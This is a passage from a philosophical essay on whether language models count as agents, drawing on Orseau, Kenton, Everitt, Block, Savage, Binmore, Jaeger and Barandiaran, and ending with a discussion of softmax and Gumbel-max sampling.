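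*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's conditions capture only functional autonomy, the flexible pursuit of fixed ends, and that free will requires the ability to revise those ends. It warns that developers could blame their systems if functional autonomy counted as free will. But List himself says that moral responsibility requires a richer kind of agency than free will does. And if a language model had functional autonomy, that would already be more than abucci grants.

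### Weighing an agent against a device

A measure of the kind that List lacks had existed for some years. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of description. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and says that the system usually does what best achieves it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the observed outputs, and $M_d$ is the probability that the device descriptions assign to them, Bayes' rule gives

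$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The device descriptions make each move depend on the previous move and on what lies directly ahead, which allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. The agent descriptions give the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step.

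When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 250 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. Inefficient behaviour can also indicate an agent. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds were still nearly 100,000 to one for an agent, because a simple rule would hardly ever have got it there.

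In one trial directly relevant to samplers, the triangle made 100 moves, each in one of four directions chosen at random with equal probability. Neither kind of description predicted these moves well, and the result was 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent. A uniform random draw alone gives an observer no reason to speak of goals.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. A device explained this path far better than an agent when the calculation allowed only fixed goals, but far worse when it allowed goals to change.

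Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating if it's too cold" and the goal-based description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They think the intentional stance fits the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, much more clearly. Without searching ahead, the network only reacts to the board, yet it still plays strongly. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

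The same reasoning, which favours short descriptions, could class a base language model as an agent whose goal is prediction. A mechanical description of the model runs to billions of numbers, but a description in terms of a goal can be as short as saying that its goal is to continue the text as the people who wrote its training data would have. This would be awkward for pbloem, who contrasts agents with next-token predictors.

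### What the system would do in a different world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and if we look only at what it does, we might credit it with the goal of stopping water. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition.

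Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. If the two cheese probabilities are swapped and the mouse learns this over many trials, a mouse that wants cheese will head left instead. It will also head left if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the ice makes it slip three times out of four.

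An experimenter can use the same method to find out what the mouse wants. Suppose the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. In principle, a series of such experiments can identify a system's decisions and the goals behind them. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right answer, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must always choose what is best for them, and the experimenter must be able to change every relevant relationship and make the agents aware of each change. What counts as a decision also depends on which variables the experimenter includes.

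Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. Suppose someone replaces the heater it controls with a cooler. If the room is at 15 degrees and the dial is at 20, the thermostat still switches the machine on, and the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so it passes the test.

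Suppose an engineer connects a base language model to the same switch. A program shows the model the current temperature, and whatever it writes next, "on" or "off", sets the switch. In the model's training text, people turn the heating on in cold rooms, so at 15 degrees it writes "on". It still writes "on" after the heater becomes a cooler, because its parameters are frozen and nothing in the prompt has changed. Counting its training as part of the system makes little difference. The training text existed before the switch did, so training would produce the same predictor whether the switch controlled a heater or a cooler. The outputs would change only if people collected new text from rooms with coolers.

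Unlike the thermostat, a model trained by reward adapts during training to the effects of its outputs. Suppose training rewards it whenever the room moves closer to 20 degrees. With a heater, it learns to write "on" at 15 degrees. If engineers repeat the training with a cooler, "on" lowers the reward, and the model learns to write "off". It also learns "off" if they keep the heater but change the rewarded temperature to 10 degrees. Once training stops, the model no longer adapts to such changes. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, counting the training process as an agent but usually not the policy it produces.

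| System | On its own | Together with what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Doesn't adapt | Adapts, because its designers would have built it differently |
| Frozen text predictor | Doesn't adapt | Adapts only if people collect new text |
| Model trained by reward | Doesn't adapt after training | Adapts, because retraining changes its answers |

On the wider view, which counts a thing's maker along with the thing, even a brick passes the test, because the brickmaker would have shaped it differently if walls worked differently. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. For a chatbot, though, the wider view mostly establishes that the company training it has goals, which is not in dispute. If pbloem means that the finished model is an agent, the model has to pass the test without the company included.

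A language model may be able to pass this test. *Discovering Agents* counts people as agents because they usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and it's easy to tell them in words. A language model also takes in words, so if the prompt says that the machine now cools the room, a capable model may well write "off" at 15 degrees without any change to its parameters. One could object that the model didn't adapt, because its policy, the whole rule from texts to tokens, already included that answer. But the same objection applies to a person, whose brain at breakfast already disposes her to react in a particular way to the news she will hear at lunch. If she counts as adapting when she is told about a change, it is hard to see why the model shouldn't. The frozen predictor in the table fails only because nobody told it about the change.

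### How far models pursue the goals they are given

In practice, researchers have measured something more modest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This separates it from skill. A poor bricklayer who does her best is fully goal-directed, and a good one who slacks isn't. Their score is

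$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow 17.5 and its towers average 16.5, then it scores 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. A system that only draws its actions uniformly at random scores zero by definition.

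The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was off by a random amount, typically about 10 percent. One task was to build the tallest two-block tower. In another, the model was given the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build these towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined all of this without giving the heights. To estimate each model's capability, the researchers tested it separately on the component skills, such as judging the height of a single block, and simulated how well those skills would combine.

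Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the gap was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

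The length of the text didn't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when they were given the whole task at once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model and not just chance effects of the prompt.

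These results come from older models in one toy world and cover only the goal given in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may take few measurements because it is also pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues mention this possibility, and add that language models may not be best understood as agents at all.

One of their side findings is a problem for judging agency by behaviour alone. Psychologists sometimes judge motivation by how long a person keeps going for smaller and smaller returns, so the researchers also counted how many measurements each model took of a single block. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command, which made them look very determined by that count. They would also pass pbloem's test of picking one answer and sticking with it, for the same reason that greedy decoding can repeat a phrase forever.

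### Block's machine

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that a judge could not expose in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers have already written down every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth.

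Block's machine would talk as sensibly as a person, yet he thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that any intelligence belonged to its programmers. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to give sensible replies, but his example also counts against defining agency by behaviour. The machine could produce a coherent, hour-long defence of a plan even though nothing in it weighs options or wants anything.

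This machine is also an almost pure case of a sampler added to a list. The random pick only adds variety to the replies. If the machine always took the first match in alphabetical order, every conversation would still be sensible, because the programmers ensured that in advance. So abucci is right that the sampler doesn't make this machine an agent. But it wouldn't be an agent without the sampler either, so the randomness can't be the reason it isn't one.

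Nobody could build Block's machine. If there were only ten sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of 100 sentences would already have $10^{100}$ possible versions, and the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block anticipated this objection and argued that a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer about every possible case, including machines too large to fit in our universe. This seems right to me as a point about definitions, and it rules out the behavioural definition of agency.

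Behaviour can still be evidence of agency. In the actual world, a system that converses sensibly for an hour can't be looking up its replies in a stored list of conversations. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are nowhere near enough to hold such a list, so a model of that size has to compute its replies in some way that needs less storage, though that way might not involve goals.

Changing the environment exposes ordinary lookup tables, which fail as soon as something happens that their makers didn't foresee. It is less useful against Block's machine, which has an entry for every message the judge could type, including "from now on, yes means no", so any change she can announce is already on the list. The machine would have nothing to say if the conversation ran past the hour, but the programmers could have made a longer list. The causal test works better on changes outside the conversation.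 If replies had different consequences and nobody mentioned it, the machine would still give the same replies, while its programmers would have written a different list. By this test, the agency belongs to the programmers, as the intelligence did for Block. *Agents and Devices*, by contrast, takes only behaviour as its input, so it would have to give the machine the same score as a person who gave the same replies.

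The remaining option is to examine the model's internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both these and the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model was given a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model follows the goal rather than the look of the map.

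The model also handled an intermediate goal, fetching a key to get through a locked door in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress from descriptions of games. A person might make the same mistake for the same reason, so it isn't clear whether this is evidence against agency or only against good judgment.

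They then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70 percent of the squares and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of that agreement is probably chance, since there are only four possible moves. Still, it suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to aim for the goal. Nobody could distinguish these causes by looking only at the moves.

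Block's machine contains only a list, so finding a map inside the model distinguishes two systems that can't be told apart by conversation. But it doesn't yet establish that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations at single layers, at positions where they had been able to read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. A behaviourist who appeals to the map needs the model to be using it, which is harder to show than that the map exists.

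## The case that agency needs a large world

The model crossed a 15 by 15 grid, which has 225 squares. It had four possible moves, and the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as success. This is a small world in abucci's sense, and abucci insists that meaningful agency "manifests in a large world". In an earlier post, abucci also wrote that decisions that matter "are not 'games' in any sense of that word". For the distinction between small and large worlds, abucci refers readers to the statistician Leonard Savage and to an idea of the economist Frank Knight.

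### Savage's omelet

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) breaks a decision into states, acts and consequences. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding, and an act assigns one consequence to each state.

In his example, your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelet. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. You have three acts:

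| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

If your preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, you choose as if you had assigned a probability to each state and a numerical utility to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest average utility. Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 10 to you, a five-egg omelet 8 and no omelet 0, and that washing a saucer or wasting a good egg lowers the value by 1. If the sixth egg has a 10 percent chance of being rotten, breaking it into the bowl averages 9 and breaking it into the saucer averages 8.8, so the bowl is better. At 20 percent, the bowl averages 8 and the saucer 8.6, so the saucer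 is better. Throwing the egg away averages about 7 in both cases.

Savage considered two ways this table might seem too simple. You may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelet. There are then four states instead of two, because the egg could be good or rotten whichever answer is true. You may also wonder what to eat if the omelet fails. "Break it into the bowl" then becomes several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the omelet fails. Savage treats every series of decisions this way, as a single choice of a plan.

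But you can add only what you have thought of. The table leaves out the possibility that the gas is off and the fact that your wife was saving the sixth egg for a cake, and you can't learn from it that these matter more than the colour of the bowl.

Savage summed up this way of planning with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite way with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before you leap means choosing one plan for the rest of your life that covers everything that might happen. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and thought we couldn't plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. His theory therefore applies only when someone deliberately confines attention to a small world, such as the egg. He couldn't give complete rules for choosing a small world, and suspected it was a matter of judgment and experience.

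In a second example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The obvious model has three certain outcomes. But how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if somebody in his family fell ill and he needed the cash. Savage calls the full situation the "grand world". One state of the small world covers many states of the grand world, so a small-world outcome that looks certain, such as "owning a convertible", is really a gamble.

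This can distort even a perfectly consistent model. Let $h$ and $g$ be two prizes, and let $P(B)$ be the probability that a person would give to an event $B$ in the grand world. Savage showed that the small-world model will instead attribute to her the probability

$$Q(B) = P(B) \times \frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

where $E(h-g)$ is the average amount by which she values $h$ above $g$, and $E(h-g \mid B)$ is the same average if $B$ happens. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one equally likely, and that a convertible is worth 3 to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a rainy one. He would rather have a ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is sunny than one that wins it if the summer is rainy. In a model that treats the convertible as a fixed prize, he seems to give sunshine a probability of 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75. Nothing in his choices between these tickets would reveal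 the mistake.

### From "grand" to "large"

Savage's grand world differs slightly from the large world that abucci refers to. Savage imagined, tongue in cheek, a person who could describe the grand world completely and give probabilities to everything in it. The economist Ken Binmore uses "large world" for situations in which nobody could do this. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), he uses the two proverbs as definitions. You are in a small world if you can always look before you leap, and in a large one if there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

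Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage restricted his theory to small worlds. The axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent, not that her beliefs be accurate. She starts from gut feelings, works out what she would believe after each piece of news she might receive, and revises her feelings wherever the answers conflict. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle when the economist Maurice Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent. A person can check all the possible news in advance only in a small world.

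The restriction affects how people should learn. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is more likely to have flu than malaria, and a test then shows it must be one of the two. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, divides both probabilities by the same number, so flu remains more likely. But the result may make her think carefully about malaria for the first time and remember that the patient has just come back from Ghana. Binmore thinks that someone who couldn't examine every possibility beforehand may sensibly change her mind like this. His own examples of events that force people to think again include the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

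Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, whereas Savage used chess as an example of a problem too big to plan through. These remarks concern different obstacles. The rules of chess fix every legal position and move, but there are too many to examine. A faster computer helps with that, but not when nobody knows what all the possibilities are. abucci's argument depends on this second obstacle, because possibilities can be fully specified even when there are too many to examine.

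Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk from uncertainty by whether objective probabilities are available. A champagne maker who knows from experience what share of the bottles will burst faces a risk, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who launches a product unlike any before it faces uncertainty, because there is no group of similar cases to count. Knightian uncertainty can also arise in a small world. Before a horse race, everyone knows which horses will run, but nobody has objective probabilities for the result. Savage's theory provides personal probabilities for such cases. The race would be a large world if the list of runners were also incomplete.

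### Jaeger's argument from the living cell

Savage and Binmore write about how to make decisions. The claim that systems confined to a small world cannot be agents comes from Johannes Jaeger, who draws mainly on biology. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) starts with what a cell does to stay alive.

A cell makes its own proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires the right mixture of chemicals around them. The cell maintains this mixture by controlling what passes through its membrane, which is itself made of the fats and proteins the cell produces. Biologists call this circular self-production autopoiesis, and the cell dies if it stops.

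This gives the cell a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to keep going. In Jaeger's view, the cell can have this goal without thinking about it. A bacterium has no thoughts, but the food it swims toward is good for the bacterium itself, whereas a full tank of fuel is good only for the car's owner. Jaeger calls an organism's capacity to set and pursue its own goals "natural agency", and attributes it to every organism.

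To stay alive, an organism must deal with surroundings of which it perceives very little, and what it does perceive may be ambiguous or misleading. Nobody tells it what its problems are. A hungry fox at the edge of a field could attend to the wind, a rustle in the grass, the shape of a cloud or many other things. Before it can find food, it has to pick out which of these are relevant.

Jaeger argues that an algorithm couldn't find the relevant features in general, because it would need a list of candidates to search. Choosing what goes on that list is another search, which needs its own list, and so on without end. Organisms do manage it, and even a bacterium has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from poisons.

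According to Jaeger, a computer program never faces the difficulty because people have dealt with it beforehand. They write the code, put the data into a usable format and decide what the program should aim for. They likewise give a language model its training text and the task of continuing it. Jaeger argues that more data wouldn't make the model an agent, because agency "is not a matter of size or scale" but of how a system is organised. Putting the program in a robot wouldn't make it one either, since people also supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software. In a cell, by contrast, the enzymes that read the genes are products of those genes.

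The sampler makes no difference to this argument. Jaeger's definition of an algorithm explicitly allows steps that draw the next operation at random from a given set, so a chatbot is running an algorithm in this sense whether it samples its output or uses greedy decoding.

### The frame problem

Jaeger calls the problem of relevance a generalised version of the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic. If a robot moves a cup from the table to the shelf, the program needs a rule for inferring that the cup is now on the shelf. It also has to infer that the wall is still white and the door still shut, which doesn't follow from the first rule. With 20 actions and 100 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 2,000 statements about what stays the same.

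Logicians have since found compact ways to express that everything stays the same unless something changes it. Philosophers took up the broader question of how a system can determine which of its beliefs to reconsider after an action without going through them all. Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still picking out thousands of effects to ignore.

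Jaeger takes the long failure to solve this problem as evidence for his view. That evidence was stronger before language models. One test of common sense, the Winograd schema challenge, uses sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asks what "it" refers to. The answer depends on knowing which facts about trophies and suitcases matter. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) mention in *Transforming Agency* that researchers now regard the test as obsolete because programs do so well on it.

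Jaeger can reply that the people who wrote the training text had already worked out what was relevant, and that the model only reproduces their judgment. This may well explain the suitcase example. But if he would give the same reply to anything a model managed to do, he couldn't count its failures as evidence for his view.

### A library that talks

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, philosophers at Spanish universities, also deny that language models are agents, but they base this on the view that agency arises from a body's activity, not on the size of the model's world. They grant that language models can comfortably count as agents if thinking consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, but they reject that picture.

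Barandiaran and Almendros use an account that Barandiaran and others published in 2009. It begins with what definitions of agency in several fields have in common: a system does something by itself, according to some goal or norm. From this they take three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: keeping itself going makes some things good for it and others bad.
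- Interactional asymmetry: the system, guided by these norms, is the source of what it does.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions. The third excludes things that merely happen to benefit a system. A nurse's care, for example, serves the patient's needs, but it isn't something the patient does.

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models fail the first condition because people build, run and maintain them, and nothing a model writes directly affects the model itself. It isn't even clear where the individual would be. The network is a set of fixed operations on whatever text arrives, and the hardware runs the same way whatever it is computing. A model's output can still help shape its successors, because developers now train some models partly on text that a model has written or graded, a practice Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe. But people decide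 which outputs to use and whether there will be a successor.

Models fail the second condition because their norms come from an external training objective and because nothing is at stake for them. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model never notices its mistakes unless somebody prompts it. This is out of date, since reasoning models often correct an earlier step mid-reply. Still, correcting a mistake doesn't make the standard the model's own, and a model that fails to correct one doesn't disintegrate as a starving bacterium does.

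Their verdict on the third condition is milder. A chatbot reacts to a prompt, and they compare its reply to something rolling down a fixed slope. They mention that the path is probabilistic but don't treat this as a step toward agency. They do give some weight to the fact that each token becomes part of the input for the next. With added software for memory, planning and tool use, a model can partly reshape the slope as it goes. This brings it closer to being the source of what it does, but without norms of its own it still isn't an agent.

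Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". An agent performs actions that it defines for itself, while such a system performs operations that outsiders define by their results. The operations still get a kind of purpose from people, because the writers of the training text had purposes and further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible. Jaeger firmly regards language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without any grasp of meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros think such dismissals make people underestimate what the models can do.

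### Whose world is small?

For Savage, a small world is a model that somebody uses. The cook may use the omelet table at breakfast and a different table at the car dealer's in the afternoon, and is an agent throughout. Jaeger borrows the term but applies it to a kind of system, the algorithm, which in his view can never leave its small world.

abucci's remark about samplers moves from one use to the other. The sampler selects from a fixed vocabulary, so it does perform a small-world operation. But a chess player also selects from a list of moves fixed by the rules, and she is still an agent. The fact that one step in a process has fixed options tells us nothing about the system that contains the step. To get from the sampler to the whole system, abucci needs something like Jaeger's argument.

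A more defensible version of the claim is that perhaps an agent doesn't always have to be in a large world, but must be able to set up small worlds for itself and notice when one no longer fits. The cook, for example, can forget about the table when she smells gas. This ability is real, and Savage's remark about judgment and experience suggests how much it involves. But a system could have it to a greater or lesser degree, and nothing in the idea restricts it to living things.

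Jaeger's stronger claim depends partly on how he measures the worlds of a bacterium and a program. He counts everything around the bacterium *E. coli* as part of its world, whether or not the bacterium can detect it. If he counted only what its five kinds of receptor can register, that world would be very small. For a program, he counts only the code, the data and the computer it runs on, so he can say that nothing in its world is hidden from it. By the standard he applies to the bacterium, a weather program also has scarce and misleading information about a world far beyond its grasp, since tomorrow's storm isn't in its data.

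*Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds?* uses "Savage's problem" to mean the dangers of using small-world methods to draw conclusions about large worlds. One of its examples of a learner is an animal looking for food. A researcher might model the animal's search with a short list of places and probabilities, but the animal would still be in a large world. The same should hold for a program. An engineer can describe it completely in formal terms, but this doesn't settle how much of the world it has to deal with.

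Jaeger could reply that a bacterium makes its own receptors, whereas people supply a program's inputs. That difference is real, but it concerns self-production, not the size of a world. A robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors, with batteries and spare parts supplied by a human crew, has to deal with far more that nobody could foresee than a bacterium sealed in a drop of water with one kind of sugar and almost nothing else. Yet on Jaeger's view the bacterium is an agent and the robot isn't. He himself writes that nothing is intrinsically relevant to an algorithm because algorithms aren't autopoietic, or self-producing. His argument would be clearer if it said that agents have to be alive.

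### Does an agent have to keep itself alive?

The best reason to think agency needs a large world is that survival explains how anything can matter to the system itself. Sugar matters to a bacterium because it helps the bacterium survive, whereas a thermostat's setting matters to the people in the room. A goal's origin is less important than Jaeger suggests, because natural selection gave the bacterium its preference for sugar, and the bacterium had no more say in this than a model has in its training. The bacterium differs from the model in that it dies if it does badly.

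But people care about many things that do nothing to keep them alive. Someone on hunger strike is plainly acting, even though what she does threatens her survival. Jaeger mentions in a footnote that most self-sacrifice among organisms benefits relatives or others of the same species, and treats human suicide as a curious exception. A hunger strike for a political cause doesn't fit easily into either group. Milder cases are common, such as staying up late to finish a crossword.

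Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer, which is that habits, like metabolism, can sustain themselves, because acting on a habit strengthens it. A person's habits together make up an identity that she tries to preserve. In their example, a philosopher struggles over the wording of a paper because she sees herself as a philosopher and wants to contribute something good.

This makes their account more plausible for people, but it also makes agency less dependent on being alive. If a network of habits can ground norms, something without a metabolism might have such a network. Today's language models would still fall short on their account, because acting doesn't change a model whose parameters are frozen. A system that kept learning from what it did, and whose later behaviour depended on preserving what it had learned, would be a harder case. Barandiaran and Almendros could still ask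 whether anything was at stake for it, but they couldn't answer just by pointing out that it has no metabolism.

### Is relevance beyond computation?

The regress Jaeger describes doesn't show that programs can't work out what is relevant, so it doesn't rule them out as agents if agents need not be alive. It shows that a system can't always decide what is relevant by first searching through what might be relevant. Something has to end the series of searches without starting another. Receptors shaped by natural selection do this in the bacterium, and parameters shaped by training could do it in the same way in a language model, by making the network respond strongly to some features of a text and hardly at all to others.

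Jaeger writes only that a large world is "probably" not formalizable. For the claim that no program can fully capture an organism, he relies on the biologist Robert Rosen and others, whose argument uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and he declines to go through it in the paper. He also grants that programs whose operations rewrite their own rules can reproduce the circular organisation of a cell, but he thinks such a program would only simulate life, because the software wouldn't build the hardware. So he has a good case that language models are not organised like living things, but he mostly assumes that no program could recognise relevance.

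A later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), makes the stronger claim in its subtitle that agency and cognition are "fundamentally not computational". They argue that an organism has to recognise what is relevant before it can apply any rules of inference. They may be right about the order, but the earlier step could still be a computation. An autofocus camera has to focus before it takes a picture, and a program does the focusing. The journal's label for the paper, "Hypothesis and Theory", seems fair.

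Some mathematics also counts against the idea that an algorithm must work with a fixed list of possibilities. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) discusses learning procedures that stay open to new concepts. A simple rule of this kind goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Suppose a naturalist on an unfamiliar island has seen ten birds: five of one species, three of a second and two of a third. To predict the next bird, she adds 1 to the count for each species and sets aside another 1 for a species she has never seen. The total is 14, so the probabilities are 6/14, 4/14 and 3/14 for the known species and 1/14 for a new one. If a new species turns up, she adds it to the list and again sets aside 1 for an unseen species.

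A computer could easily follow this rule without a list of the island's species. Jaeger could still object that the programmer decided to count birds, so the rule only adds entries to a frame that somebody else chose. Following the rule wouldn't reveal that the interesting thing on the island was the volcano. The objection is fair for De Morgan's rule, but it doesn't show that every algorithm has the same limit.

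In a published review of the 2024 paper *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a critic objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only classical computation and leave out unconventional ways of processing information. The critic sketches a synthesis that might solve the problem of relevance computationally. Even if this worked, it would have little bearing on today's chatbots, because they run on conventional computers.

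## What the sampler contributes to the whole system

abucci also made a narrower claim, that tacking a sampling algorithm "to the end of a selection process" confers no agency, "no matter how complicated" the algorithm is. A chatbot's sampler runs for every token, not just at the end, so the first phrase misplaces it. Whether the claim holds for any algorithm, however complicated, depends on how broadly we define "sampler".

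### Choosing and drawing by the same formula

The Gumbel-max trick lets a program draw from the next-token distribution without computing the probabilities. The program adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the largest total. The noise for each token is G = −ln(−ln U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. In the lunch example, the scores are 2 for "soup", 1 for "rice" and 0 for "fish". If the random numbers are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are then 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the program picks "rice".

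Over many repetitions "soup" wins 67 percent of the time, exactly as softmax requires. To see why, imagine that each token has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment. The quantity −ln U behaves like the waiting time of a clock that takes one minute on average, and dividing it by e to the power of the score makes the clock faster. The token with the highest total is always the one whose clock rings first. The three clocks have average rates of 7.39, 2.72 and 1 ring per minute, or 11.11 together, so the first ring comes from the "soup" clock with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. In general,

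$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty e^{z_i}\, e^{-t\sum_j e^{z_j}}\,dt = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the integral adds up, over every moment t, the chance that token i's clock rings then and no clock has rung before.

Multiplying the noise by T gives the same winner as dividing the scores by T. Temperature therefore sets the size of the noise, and greedy decoding is the case where the noise is zero.

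In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula in a model of human choice, known as the logit, to forecast how many commuters would take a new railway in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the model, a commuter assigns a value to each way of getting to work and picks the one with the highest value. The economist can observe some influences on that value, such as the fare and the length of the journey, but not others, such as a bad knee or a dislike of crowds. If the unobserved part of the value varies like Gumbel noise, softmax gives the share of commuters who take each option.

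Economists use the softmax formula to model commuters' choices. Each commuter may know exactly what she wants, because the noise in the model represents what the economist doesn't know about her. In a language model, the noise comes from a random number generator and is unrelated to the options. Since the formula fits both cases equally well, we can't infer from a language model's use of softmax whether it is choosing or only drawing at random.

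Two samplers with identical probabilities can still respond differently when the scores change. Suppose the program throws a dart at a line, as in the first method of sampling, and the random number is 0.60, which gives "soup". If we raise the score of "fish" from 0 to 1 and keep the same random number, the stretch for "soup" shrinks to 0.58 and the dart lands on "rice". The program has switched from "soup" to "rice" even though only the score of "fish" changed. Gumbel-max never does this. If the noise stays the same, raising the score of "fish" either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to "fish". To that extent, Gumbel-max responds to scores as a consistent person responds to her preferences, though the noise is still arbitrary.

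### One word that changes the answer

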